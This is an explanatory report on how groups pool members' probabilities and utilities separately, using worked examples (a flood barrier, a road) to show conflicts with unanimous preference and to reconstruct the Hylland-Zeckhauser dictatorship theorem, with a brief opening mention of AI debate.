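# Pooling a group's probabilities and utilities separately: conflicts with unanimous preference, and what they mean for AI debate

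## What does it mean to pool a group's probabilities and utilities separately?

Separate pooling is a way for a group to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The group combines its members' beliefs about the facts into one set of probabilities, and their judgements of how good or bad each outcome would be into one set of utilities. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Decision theory recommends the same calculation for a single person. Separate pooling has a further advantage for a group, because the people who know most about the facts needn't be the people whose values count.

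A group that pools its members' probabilities and utilities separately will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that, given a few other conditions that look harmless, a group avoids this conflict only if it always uses one member's beliefs as its own. AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before human judges, has the same problem when one panel of judges settles the facts and another decides how much each consequence counts.

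### Expected utility

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory of individual choice its standard form in 1954. He described a decision in terms of states of the world, consequences and options. States are the ways things might turn out, and exactly one of them will be true. Consequences are what people may end up with. An option (also called an "act" or "prospect") assigns a consequence to every state.

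Suppose a river town has a council of two, Marta and Jonas, who must decide in autumn whether to build a flood barrier. The two possible states are a winter with a flood and a winter without one. If the council builds, the town stays dry in either state but has spent the money. If the council waits, the town either floods, or stays dry and keeps its money.

Marta thinks a flood has probability 0.6. This is her subjective probability: her own degree of belief, which another sensible person might not share. She gives utility 1 to a dry town with its money, 0.7 to a dry town that has paid for a barrier, and 0 to a flooded town. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of what the option yields there:

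- Waiting: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- Building: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7

So Marta wants the barrier, though she need not do this arithmetic. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Savage showed that anyone whose preferences among options satisfy seven axioms chooses as if by calculating such a sum, and that those preferences determine the person's probabilities uniquely. The older theory of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, from 1944, dealt only with lotteries, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, where the probabilities are part of the description of the option, so everyone uses the same ones.

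### Putting utilities on one scale

Marta's utility of 0.7 for the barrier comes from comparing it with gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a utility scale with a person's best and worst consequences as endpoints and places everything else between them. Suppose Marta can have either the barrier for certain or a gamble that yields her best consequence with some probability and her worst otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when the chance of the best is 70%, the barrier has utility 0.7 for her.

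The numbers assigned to the endpoints are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Marta's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change how she ranks the options. The choice of scale doesn't matter for one person, but it affects averages across people.

Suppose Jonas puts the probability of a flood at 0.3 and reports his utilities on a scale from 0 to 100, with the barrier at 50. Averaging his utilities with Marta's raw numbers gives 50.5 for the best consequence, 25.35 for the barrier and 0 for the flood. At the two members' average flood probability of 0.45, waiting has an expected utility of 0.55 × 50.5, or about 27.8, which is higher than the barrier's 25.35. Marta's utilities have almost no influence on this result, only because she used smaller numbers.

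The usual repair is to rescale each member's utilities so that the worst consequence gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst)

Jonas's 50 becomes 0.5, so the barrier averages 0.6 and now beats waiting, which scores 0.55. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) normalises utilities this way. Economists call a group that adds up utilities on this scale "relative utilitarian".

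Rescaling is a debatable convention because it treats the distance between best and worst as equally large for everyone. If Marta lives on the riverbank and Jonas on the hill, a flood might hurt her far more, yet both of their utilities span exactly one unit. Mongin and Pivato reconstruct a more basic objection from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose somebody prefers a coin flip between $1,000 and nothing to a sure $500. Any utilities that represent this preference by expected utility put a bigger gap between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500, which seems to mean that the second $500 would please the person more than the first. But replacing the utility of every gamble with its cube root would keep the ranking of gambles the same (though the numbers would no longer be expected values), and could reverse which gap is bigger. The choices reveal an attitude to risk, and inferring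 strength of feeling from them takes further argument. Mongin and Pivato don't think this defeats the approach, since extra axioms can make the numbers measure strength of feeling, and the critics have shown only that the numbers might not measure it.

The scale also depends on which consequences are on the list. Suppose the council adds one that Marta finds much worse than a flood and Jonas finds no worse, such as the permanent evacuation of the riverbank. Marta's utility for a flood might then rise from 0 to 0.5, and her utility for the barrier from 0.7 to 0.85. The gap between them halves while Jonas's stays the same, so Marta now has less influence on the original question, even though neither of them has changed their mind about it.

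### The recipe for a group

Decision analysts, who help organisations make such choices, have a method for groups. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) traces it to a 1968 textbook by Howard Raiffa, who considered a decision maker consulting several experts. Each expert assigns probabilities to the scenarios and utilities to the outcomes. The decision maker averages the probabilities, averages the utilities, and computes expected utility from the two averages.

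Averaging probabilities is called linear pooling. Each member gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the group's probability for a state is the sum of the members' probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. The weights can reflect how much the group trusts each member's judgement. There are other methods, such as geometric pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. But *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (Bradley 2007) reports a theorem by Carl Wagner that supports linear pooling. When there are at least three states, a pooling method must be a weighted average if it always returns coherent probabilities, accepts any combination of individual opinions, keeps any probability on which all members agree, and sets the group's probability for a state using only the members' probabilities for that state.

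With equal weights the council's numbers come out as follows.

| | Marta | Jonas | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Utility: dry town, money kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility: dry town, barrier paid for | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Utility: flooded town | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of building | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of waiting | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

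The council builds. Jonas would have waited, but he can see where he lost, and he can keep arguing about the river or the money as separate questions.

Much of the appeal of pooling probabilities and utilities separately is that a person can have a different weight for each. Mongin and Pivato describe the usual view that a person's probabilities can be right or wrong in a way that utilities can't, so an outside observer may dispute the probabilities but must accept the utilities. On that view, it would be odd to give each person the same weight for both. Evidence bears on whether the river will flood, and a hydrologist knows more about the river than the residents do, but has no special knowledge of what a flooded house means to its owner. The town can therefore put most of the weight for probabilities on the hydrologist and most of the weight for utilities on the residents. It could even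 take the probabilities and utilities from entirely different people.

Pooling separately also has the advantage of preventing cyclic preferences. A group with one probability function and one utility function ranks its options by expected utility, so it can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as it easily can under majority voting.

### Unanimity before and after the facts are in

A group that pools may overrule some of its members, as the council overruled Jonas. Overruling all of them at once seems much harder to excuse, and the Pareto principle forbids it. The principle, which is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and has several forms, requires the group's preference to follow its members' preferences wherever they agree.

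- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B.
- Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between A and B, so is the group.
- Strong Pareto: Pareto indifference holds, and if no member prefers B to A while at least one prefers A to B, the group prefers A.

The weak and strong forms differ when some members have a strict preference and the rest are indifferent. If Jonas prefers A and Marta is indifferent, the strong form requires the council to prefer A, while the weak form doesn't constrain the council. Mongin (1997) notes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the weak form covers only unanimous strict preference.

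Whether members agree can also depend on when they are asked. In an ex ante comparison, made before the uncertainty is resolved, each member ranks the options using their own probabilities and utilities. An ex post comparison ranks the consequences themselves, state by state. Marta and Jonas rank the three consequences identically, with money kept on top and a flood at the bottom, so once winter is over they will agree on what the council should have done, whatever happened with the river. In autumn they disagree, because they differ about how likely the flood is and how much the barrier's cost matters compared with a flood. The ex post Pareto principle therefore requires the council to rank the consequences as its members do, while the ex ante principle doesn't constrain its choice, because the members rank the options differently.

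The ex ante principle is more demanding than the ex post principle. Mongin and Pivato point out that a consequence is equivalent to an option that yields it in every state, so a group that respects unanimity about all options also respects it about consequences. The reverse does not hold. If every member assigns x a higher utility than y, the weighted average of their utilities is also higher for x. Separate pooling therefore satisfies the ex post principle as long as every member's utilities have positive weight, and the conflict with unanimous preference arises ex ante.

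### Harsanyi's theorem

In one important case there is no conflict at all. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked with lotteries whose probabilities everyone shares. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group obeys the Pareto principle. It follows that the group's utility W must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

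W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The result surprised people because none of the assumptions involves addition. Pareto indifference is enough for the formula, though the weights a₁, …, aₙ may then be zero or negative. With strong Pareto, one can always choose positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the sum comes from by dividing fruit between two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from coconut (0) to banana (1), Ann's utility for an apple is *a* and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. What is it worth to the group that Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the answer *x* and toss a fair coin in two ways:

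- First gamble: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- Second gamble: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Both gambles give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference the group is too. To the group, the first gamble is worth half of *x*, and the second is worth half of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

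Each of those halves reduces to one person's utility. When Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's preferences matter, and she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a*. So the group values her apple at *a* times *w*, where *w* is the group's utility for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". Similarly, it values Bob's strawberry at *s* times a corresponding weight *v*. So *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

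Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight changes nothing, so choosing a common scale and choosing the weights amount to the same decision. In particular, the theorem doesn't show that the group should use the 0-to-1 scale with equal weights.

The theorem does guarantee that separate pooling respects unanimous preferences when everyone holds the same probabilities. Linear pooling then returns those shared probabilities. The group's expected utility for any option is the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities for it, because the order of summing over members and states doesn't matter. So if every member's expected utility is higher for A than for B, and the weights are positive, the group's is higher too. Suppose Marta and Jonas both put the probability of the flood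 at 0.45. Building is then worth 0.7 to her and 0.5 to him, and waiting is worth 0.55 to each. The group's expected utilities are the averages, 0.6 for building and 0.55 for waiting.

The guarantee depends on everyone believing that the coin in the fruit example is fair. If Bob thinks heads is more likely than tails, he prefers the first gamble, which gives him his strawberry on heads, so we can no longer infer the group's indifference from his and Ann's. Harsanyi could assume that people agree on the probabilities because he worked with lotteries. Gilboa and colleagues consider this assumption rather restrictive, since much disagreement in a society is about which policy will bring the peace and prosperity that everyone wants.

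## How can pooled numbers reject an option that every member prefers?

Harsanyi's guarantee no longer holds when members disagree about the probabilities, and a conflict can arise with just two judges and two options. Suppose a town asks the judges whether it should build a new road or repair the old one. If most drivers use the new road to come into town (event E), the town gets more trade and more traffic (consequence c). If most drivers use it to go around the town, the streets become quieter and the shops lose customers (c′). Repairing the old road would leave things much as they are however people drive (m).

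Option a is building the new road, and option d is repairing the old one. Judge 1 wants trade and thinks E is likely, while Judge 2 wants quiet and thinks E is unlikely. Both find d acceptable.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of c (trade) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility of c′ (quiet) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of m (repair) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
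| Expected utility of a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Judge 1 expects the road to bring the trade she wants, so for her it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Judge 2 expects it to bring the quiet he wants, so for him it scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Both prefer the road to the repair by 0.2. But the group gives E an even chance and gives either result a utility of 0.5, so the road scores only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The group repairs the old road, which neither of its members wanted. (Whether it ought to respect an agreement between people who expect opposite things is a separate question.)

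### Where the 0.5 comes from

Multiplying an average probability by an average utility combines each judge's probabilities with both judges' utilities. The road therefore gets four scores, one for each combination:

| | Judge 1's utilities | Judge 2's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Judge 2's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The group's 0.5 for the road is the average of all four scores. The two scores of 0.8 are the judges' own. The other two, both 0.2, are for hypothetical people, one who expects trade but wants quiet and one who expects quiet but wants trade. Both would dislike the road, and their scores make up half of the average. The repair scores 0.6 in every combination, so averaging doesn't change its score.

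The same conflict arises if both judges give the repair the same value, anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Unequal weights don't reliably remove it. If Judge 1 has weight w for both probabilities and utilities, and Judge 2 has weight 1 − w, the road's pooled score is 0.8 − 1.2 × w × (1 − w). A repair worth 0.6 still wins unless one judge has more than about 79% of the weight. Even at 90%, the road scores 0.69, so the conflict would return if the repair were worth 0.7 to both judges.

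Geometric pooling gives the same result as linear pooling here. The geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.4 for both E and its opposite, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.5 each. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem implies that other ways of blending members' beliefs can't remove the conflict in general either.

### The gap is a covariance

An option's gap is the average of the members' expected utilities for it minus its score under separate pooling. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the road and zero for the repair. It has a general formula, which was worked out for this report rather than taken from a published source.

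Write pᵢ(s) for member i's probability of state s, and uᵢ(s) for the utility that member i gives to what the option yields in s. Suppose each member has the same weight for probabilities as for utilities, and let "mean" stand for the weighted average across members. Then:

- Average of the members' expected utilities = Σₛ mean[pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(s)]
- Score under separate pooling = Σₛ mean[pᵢ(s)] × mean[uᵢ(s)]

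Separate pooling takes the averages before multiplying, while the members multiply before anyone averages. The mean of a product minus the product of the means is the definition of covariance, so subtracting one line from the other gives:

gap = Σₛ covariance across members of pᵢ(s) and uᵢ(s)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it for one state, we subtract the group's average probability from each member's probability and the group's average utility from each member's utility, multiply the two differences, and average the products over the members. The covariance is positive if members who think the state more likely also tend to like the option's outcome there more, and negative if they tend to like it less.

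In the two-judge example, Judge 1's probability of E is 0.3 above the average of 0.5, and her utility for trade is 0.5 above the average, so the product is 0.15. Judge 2 is below average by the same amounts, so the product is again 0.15. The covariance in state E is the average of the two products, 0.15. If E doesn't happen, the road brings quiet, which Judge 2 both expects and wants, and the same arithmetic gives a covariance of 0.15. The two covariances add up to 0.3, which matches the gap.

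The formula needs a second term if the group weights probabilities and utilities differently, as the river town did when it trusted its hydrologist about the flood. The average of the members' expected utilities and the covariances then both use the utility weights. The second term is the amount by which the pooled score would rise if the group also used the utility weights to pool probabilities. It can be positive or negative, and it reflects the group's greater trust in some members' judgement of the facts.

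### When the gap vanishes

If all members share the same probabilities, no member's probability for any state differs from the average, so every covariance is zero and Harsanyi's result holds. The covariances are also zero if all members assign the same utility to each consequence the option can yield, however much their probabilities differ. In either case, the pooled numbers cannot conflict with a unanimous preference, even if the weights on members' probabilities differ from the weights on their utilities.

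Marta and Jonas, the river town's council, disagreed about both the probability of a flood and the cost of a barrier, but their gaps were still zero. The gap for waiting was zero because they gave the same utilities to both of its possible consequences. The gap for building was zero because it had only one possible consequence. Marta's probability of a flood and her utility for the barrier were both above average, so the covariance in the flood state was 0.015. Her probability of the dry state was below average by the same amount, so the covariance there was −0.015, and the two cancel. The same cancellation occurs for every option whose consequence is certain, because each member's probabilities add up to one.

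The gap is also zero if beliefs and values are unrelated across the group. Suppose the town adds one judge who expects trade and wants quiet, and another who expects quiet and wants trade. Now each of the four combinations in the table is held by a judge, and the road's 0.5 is the actual average across the panel. But the new judges prefer the repair, so the group no longer overrules a unanimous preference by choosing it.

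If the gap is zero for every option, the group can't reverse a unanimous preference, just as when everyone shares the same probabilities. The group rejects the preferred option when that option's gap exceeds the other option's gap by more than the members' average margin of preference. For the road and the repair, the difference in gaps is 0.3 and the margin is 0.2, so the group reverses the members' preference.

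### When the gap is large

With two equally weighted members, the covariance in a state is a quarter of the difference between their probabilities times the difference between their utilities. Summing over the states shows that the gap is at most half the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, times the largest difference between their utilities for any consequence. For the two judges this limit is ½ × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3, which equals their actual gap. For the council it was ½ × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

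*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example similar to the two-judge one, but with stronger disagreement. One agent gives a state 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. A gamble yields each agent's favorite consequence in the state that agent expects, so both score it at 0.9. The alternative is a sure outcome worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. The first agent is indifferent and the second prefers the gamble, so strong Pareto requires the group to choose the gamble. Averaging the probabilities and utilities separately gives the gamble 0.5 and the sure outcome 0.85.

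Brandl also points out that no shared belief would make both agents prefer the gamble. If they shared any probability between 20% and 90% for the first state, both would prefer the sure outcome. Similarly, Judge 1 wants the road only if E has a probability above 0.6, and Judge 2 wants it only if the probability is below 0.4, so no shared probability would make both want it. At the pooled probability of 0.5, each judge would choose the repair by their own values. So the group's choice is the one both members would make if they held the group's beliefs, though neither does.

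The gap can also be negative, in which case pooling flatters an option that the members dislike. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, adapts an example from Raiffa's textbook in which both options are uncertain. Alice gives the two states probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and Bob gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Their utilities are:

| | Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 1 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
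| Option x | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Option y | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Alice scores y at 5.0 and x at 4.4, and Bob scores y at 6.9 and x at 4.1. Both prefer y, but the pooled scores are 6 for x and 4.45 for y. The covariance formula accounts for the whole reversal. Each person tends to expect the state in which y does well for them, so y's gap, its average score minus its pooled score, is 1.5. Each tends to think x would do well only in the less likely state, so x's gap is −1.75. Pooling therefore shifts the comparison by 3.25 in favour of x, which outweighs y's average lead of 1.7. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent the reversal, since x still wins by about 0.56 to 0.38.

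High stakes widen the gap further. For example, in the duel described by Gilboa and colleagues, two men both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure of winning.

Pooling can override only weak unanimous preferences when members' utilities nearly agree. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) considers a group that pools its members' probabilities but uses one member's utilities. If everyone else's utility for each consequence is within ε/2 of that member's, the group's score for every option is within ε/2 of the average of the members' expected utilities. The group can therefore reject a unanimously preferred option only if, averaged over members, its expected utility exceeds that of the chosen option by at most ε.

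One of Nascimento's examples has three states. One member gives them probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and the other gives ¼, ¼ and ½. With ε set at 0.1, their utilities for the three possible prizes differ by at most 0.05, so the group's score can be off by at most 0.05. If the group averaged their utilities too, the two-member limit above would reduce this to about 0.006. The possible error is therefore small for a group that disagrees mainly about facts, but these limits don't rule out a large error for the two judges, whose utilities for trade are as far apart as the scale permits.

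### How common are such cases?

Mongin gives a recipe for producing unanimous preferences out of opposed beliefs and values. It starts with two consequences, c and c′, that two people rank in opposite ways, and an event E that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Option a yields c if E happens and c′ otherwise. Option b does the reverse, yielding c′ if E happens and c otherwise. Each person's margin of preference for a over b simplifies to a product:

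[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

Both factors are positive for the person who expects E and prefers c, and both are negative for the person who doesn't expect E and prefers c′. The product is positive in each case, so both people prefer a. In the two-judge example, each judge scores a at 0.8 and b at 0.2.

Separate pooling averages the two factors before multiplying them. With the judges' numbers, both averages are zero, so the group is indifferent between an option that everyone scores at 0.8 and one that everyone scores at 0.2. With less symmetrical numbers, the group can prefer the option that every judge rejects. Suppose one judge gives E a probability of 0.9 and slightly prefers c to c′, with utilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The other gives E a probability of 0.4 and strongly prefers c′, with utilities of 0 for c and 1 for c′. Both prefer a to b, by 0.16 and 0.2. The first judge's belief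 and the second judge's utilities dominate the averages, so the group considers E likely (0.65) and c′ better (0.7 against 0.3). It therefore chooses b by 0.56 to 0.44.

Pooling discards the information about which beliefs go with which values. In a second pair of judges, one might give E a probability of 0.8 and want c′, while the other gives it 0.2 and wants c. Their pooled numbers are the same as the original judges', yet both of them prefer b to a. Any method that pools probabilities and utilities separately and ignores who holds which opinion must treat the two pairs alike, so it can't follow both pairs' unanimous preferences.

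Mongin argues that unanimous preferences of this kind are plentiful. It is enough for two people to assign different probabilities to some event and to rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways, even if they aren't on opposite sides of even odds about anything at first. Savage's axioms imply that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller events in any proportion, so a small difference of opinion can be turned into the kind that the recipe requires.

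Suppose one person gives an event F a probability of 0.30, another gives it 0.25, and both accept that a roulette wheel, unconnected with F, has a 30% chance of stopping on red. If E is the event that F happens or the wheel stops on red, the first person's probability for E is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the second's is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. These probabilities are on opposite sides of even odds, so if the two people also disagree about c and c′, both will prefer a to b or both will prefer b to a. Wheels with slightly different proportions of red would also work, so there are infinitely many such cases. Mongin suspects that rivals to expected utility theory would face similar cases if they treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting and cover a rich enough range of options, but he doesn't investigate this.

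"Infinitely many" counts the options that someone could describe, so we can't infer much from it about how often a real group will meet one. Savage's framework allows every assignment of consequences to states, including bets on roulette wheels that no council would consider. Some of the preferences are also very weak. In the wheel example, the margin is only 2% of the gap between c and c′ for one person and 5% for the other. The averages of the two factors also often have the same sign, and then the group prefers a, as its members do. A serious conflict requires large disagreements about both facts and values, with people expecting what they want.

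## Why did Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that only one member's beliefs can count?

Averaging led to rejecting the road that both judges wanted, and neither unequal weights nor geometric pooling reliably prevented this. Raiffa had noticed in 1968 that people can agree on an option for opposite reasons, and Mongin and Pivato credit him with prompting Hylland and Zeckhauser's work on the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem rules out every formula except those that always adopt the same member's beliefs.

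### The conditions

Write p₁, …, pₙ for the members' probabilities and u₁, …, uₙ for their utilities. The group has a belief rule f, which turns members' probabilities into group probabilities P, and a value rule g, which turns members' utilities into group utilities U. It then ranks options by expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser impose four conditions:

- Belief separation: the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs. In symbols, P = f(p₁, …, pₙ).
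- Value separation: the group's values depend only on its members' values. In symbols, U = g(u₁, …, uₙ).
- Belief unanimity: if all members hold the same probabilities, the group holds them too. In symbols, f(p, …, p) = p.
- Pareto optimality: the group never picks an option when every member prefers another available one. In symbols, if Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(A(s)) > Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(B(s)) for every member i, then Σₛ P(s)U(A(s)) > Σₛ P(s)U(B(s)). Here A(s) is what option A yields in state s.

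The rules must also work for any beliefs and utilities that members might have. Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that some member d is a dictator over beliefs, meaning that f(p₁, …, pₙ) = p_d whatever the others think.

Each condition seems reasonable by itself. Whether a new road will bring drivers into town doesn't depend on how much anyone would value the extra business, so a council that let its members' wishes affect its forecast would be engaging in wishful thinking. Value separation guards against the opposite mistake, in which people decide that they never wanted something because they don't expect to get it.

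### One probability for every pattern of tastes

The proof given here is a reconstruction from these conditions, not Hylland and Zeckhauser's own. It begins with the two judges. Judge 1 gives E a probability of 0.8 and wants trade (c), Judge 2 gives it 0.2 and wants quiet (c′), and both prefer the road, a, to its mirror image, b. If the group's probability for E is q, its own margin of preference for a over b is:

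(2q − 1) × [U(c) − U(c′)]

The group agrees with the judges only if this product is positive. If the group's probability is 0.5, the first factor is zero, so the group fails to agree with them whatever its utilities are. If the group values trade and quiet equally, the second factor is zero, so it fails to agree whatever its probabilities are. The group therefore has to side with the same judge about both the facts and the values.

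If the group prefers trade, a probability of 0.7 passes this test. A stricter test compares the road with a roulette wheel that yields trade with a stated chance t and quiet otherwise. Everyone accepts the stated chance, and so does the group. For any member, the margin of preference for the road over the wheel is:

[pᵢ(E) − t] × [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)]

When t is 0.75, Judge 1 prefers the road by 0.05, because it gives her a slightly better chance of trade than the wheel does. Judge 2 prefers it by 0.55, because he expects it to bring quiet. But a group that wants trade and gives E a probability of 0.7 prefers the wheel. Both judges prefer the road for every t between 0.2 and 0.8, so to match them, a group that prefers trade must give E a probability of at least 0.8. By the same reasoning, a group that prefers quiet must give E at most 0.2.

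Now suppose that both judges had wanted trade, with the same beliefs as before. Both would then have preferred a wheel with an 85% chance of trade to the road, so the group's probability for E must be below 0.85. The same goes for every chance above 0.8, so it can't exceed 0.8. Both would also have preferred the road to any wheel with a chance below 0.2, so the group's probability can't be below 0.2 either.

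If the judges both want trade, any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is safe. If they want opposite things, only probabilities of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8 are safe. A group that could adjust its probability to its members' tastes might use 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Belief separation rules this out, because it requires the group's probability to depend only on the judges' beliefs, which are the same in both cases. The belief rule must therefore return a single number that is safe in both, and the only such numbers are 0.2 and 0.8, the judges' own probabilities.

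### Why it is always the same member

Value separation turns this into a dictatorship. When Judge 1 wants trade and Judge 2 wants quiet, the value rule makes the group prefer one or the other, and that preference can't change when the judges' beliefs do. Suppose the group prefers trade. Let Judge 1's probability for E fall to 0.3 and Judge 2's rise to 0.6. Both judges now prefer any wheel with a chance of trade between 0.3 and 0.6 to the road. The group must prefer those wheels too, so its probability for E can be at most 0.3. It can't be below 0.3 either, because no member's probability is lower than that. So the group has followed Judge 1 again, and it must do so for every event and every pair of beliefs. If it had preferred quiet, it would have had to follow Judge 2.

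With three judges, using a majority or a median does not avoid the problem. Suppose there are three possible states, and each judge gives a different one a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Say that a judge "prevails alone" if the group prefers trade when that judge wants trade and the other two want quiet. By the wheel argument, the group's probability for a state is 0.8 if the judge who gave it 0.8 prevails alone, and 0.1 otherwise. The group's three probabilities would add up to 0.3 if no judge prevailed alone, and to at least 1.7 if more than one did. They must add up to 1, so exactly one judge prevails alone.

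The group always adopts the beliefs of the judge who prevails alone. Suppose Judge 1 prevails alone, and the three judges give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Judge 2 can't prevail alone, so he can't raise the group's probability above 0.5. Judge 3 can't prevail alone either, so he can't lower it below 0.5. The group's probability is therefore 0.5, the same as Judge 1's. If Judge 1's probability is the highest or lowest of the three, the group adopts it because she prevails alone.

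The argument extends to a group of any size by replacing the judges with blocs. When the members form three blocs, exactly one bloc prevails against the rest. That bloc can then be split in two, with everyone else as the third bloc. Everyone else can't prevail, because the group would then sometimes give a probability of 0.8 both to an event and to its opposite. So one of the two parts of the winning bloc prevails, and repeated splitting eventually leaves a single person.

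The proof relies on a case in which people agree while expecting and wanting opposite things. Mongin and Pivato think any proof of a closely related theorem of Mongin's must use such a case.

### What happens to the utilities

Hylland and Zeckhauser's conclusion makes using only one member's probabilities necessary for avoiding the conflict, but it isn't sufficient, because pooling everyone's utilities can still cause the conflict. If the group uses Judge 1's probability of 0.8 with the judges' average utilities, the road still scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the repair still wins with 0.6.

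Under the conditions used in the proof, the group must also follow Judge 1's values. When she and Judge 2 disagreed about trade and quiet, the group's preference had to match its probability for E. Since that probability is always hers, the group must prefer trade whenever she does, no matter how strongly Judge 2 objects. The same argument applies when gambles replace trade and quiet, so the group must rank all gambles as Judge 1 does, and its utilities can differ from hers only in scale.

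Giving the two roles to different members therefore doesn't solve the problem. If Judge 1 supplies all the probabilities and Judge 2 all the utilities, the road scores 0.2 and the repair scores 0.6. With one dictator over beliefs and another over values, the group rejects the judges' shared preference for the road by a wider margin than it did with equal averaging.

In the theorem, a "dictator" is a member whose beliefs the rule always reproduces. This person needn't have any power over the others, and might be the best-informed member. A rule fails if it rejects a unanimous preference for even one combination of beliefs, utilities and options, so a rule without a dictator may still respect unanimous preferences in most decisions.

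### Giving up one condition

Without value separation, the group's utilities could depend on its members' beliefs. The group could then adopt both the beliefs and the utilities of its most confident member, meaning the one who gives some single state the highest probability, with a fixed order for breaking ties. This rule never overrides a unanimous preference, because the group's ranking is always some member's ranking. The member it follows can change from one decision to the next. Giving up belief separation instead would allow a similar rule in which the group follows whichever member dislikes traffic most. Neither rule is much of a compromise, since the group still copies one person completely in each decision. Averaging can still override a unanimous preference even when beliefs and utilities are allowed to influence each other.

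Belief unanimity does less work than the others. In the proof above, it follows from the rest: if every member gives an event the same probability, the wheels force the group to give it that probability too. The condition matters when the utility of a consequence can depend on the state in which it occurs, as when money is worth less to someone whose house is under water. Suppose Marta from the river town is the dictator and gives a flood a probability of 0.6. The group could double her weight on the flood relative to the dry state, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and then halve all her utilities in the flood state. The two changes cancel:

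- Flood: 0.75 × ½ = 0.375
- Dry: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

These are in the same proportion as 0.6 and 0.4, so the group ranks all options as Marta does, even though its beliefs need not match hers or anyone else's. Belief unanimity rules this out, because the group would give a flood a probability of 0.75 even if every member gave it 0.6. Dropping the condition therefore only allows the group's probabilities to differ from its dictator's.

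Weakening the Pareto condition allows pooling rules in which every member can influence the result. Gilboa and colleagues apply the condition only where members' beliefs agree in a certain sense, and find that the group's probabilities and utilities must then both be weighted averages of its members'. Dietrich also requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it learns something, and he arrives at averaged utilities with geometrically pooled probabilities. Under either approach, the group may override some unanimous preferences, and whether that is acceptable depends on why the members agree.

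A group can also keep all four conditions and give up the requirement that its rules work for every combination of opinions. Pooling then avoids the conflict with unanimous preferences if members are certain to share either their probabilities or their utilities. This is less reliable when people's beliefs are too vague for a single number. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each hold a set of probabilities, such as every chance of a flood between 30% and 60%. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a group can take everyone's tastes into account under the Pareto principle only if its members share at least one probability distribution. The 2025 paper proves that, under a variant of the principle, the conflict remains even if everyone holds exactly the same set.

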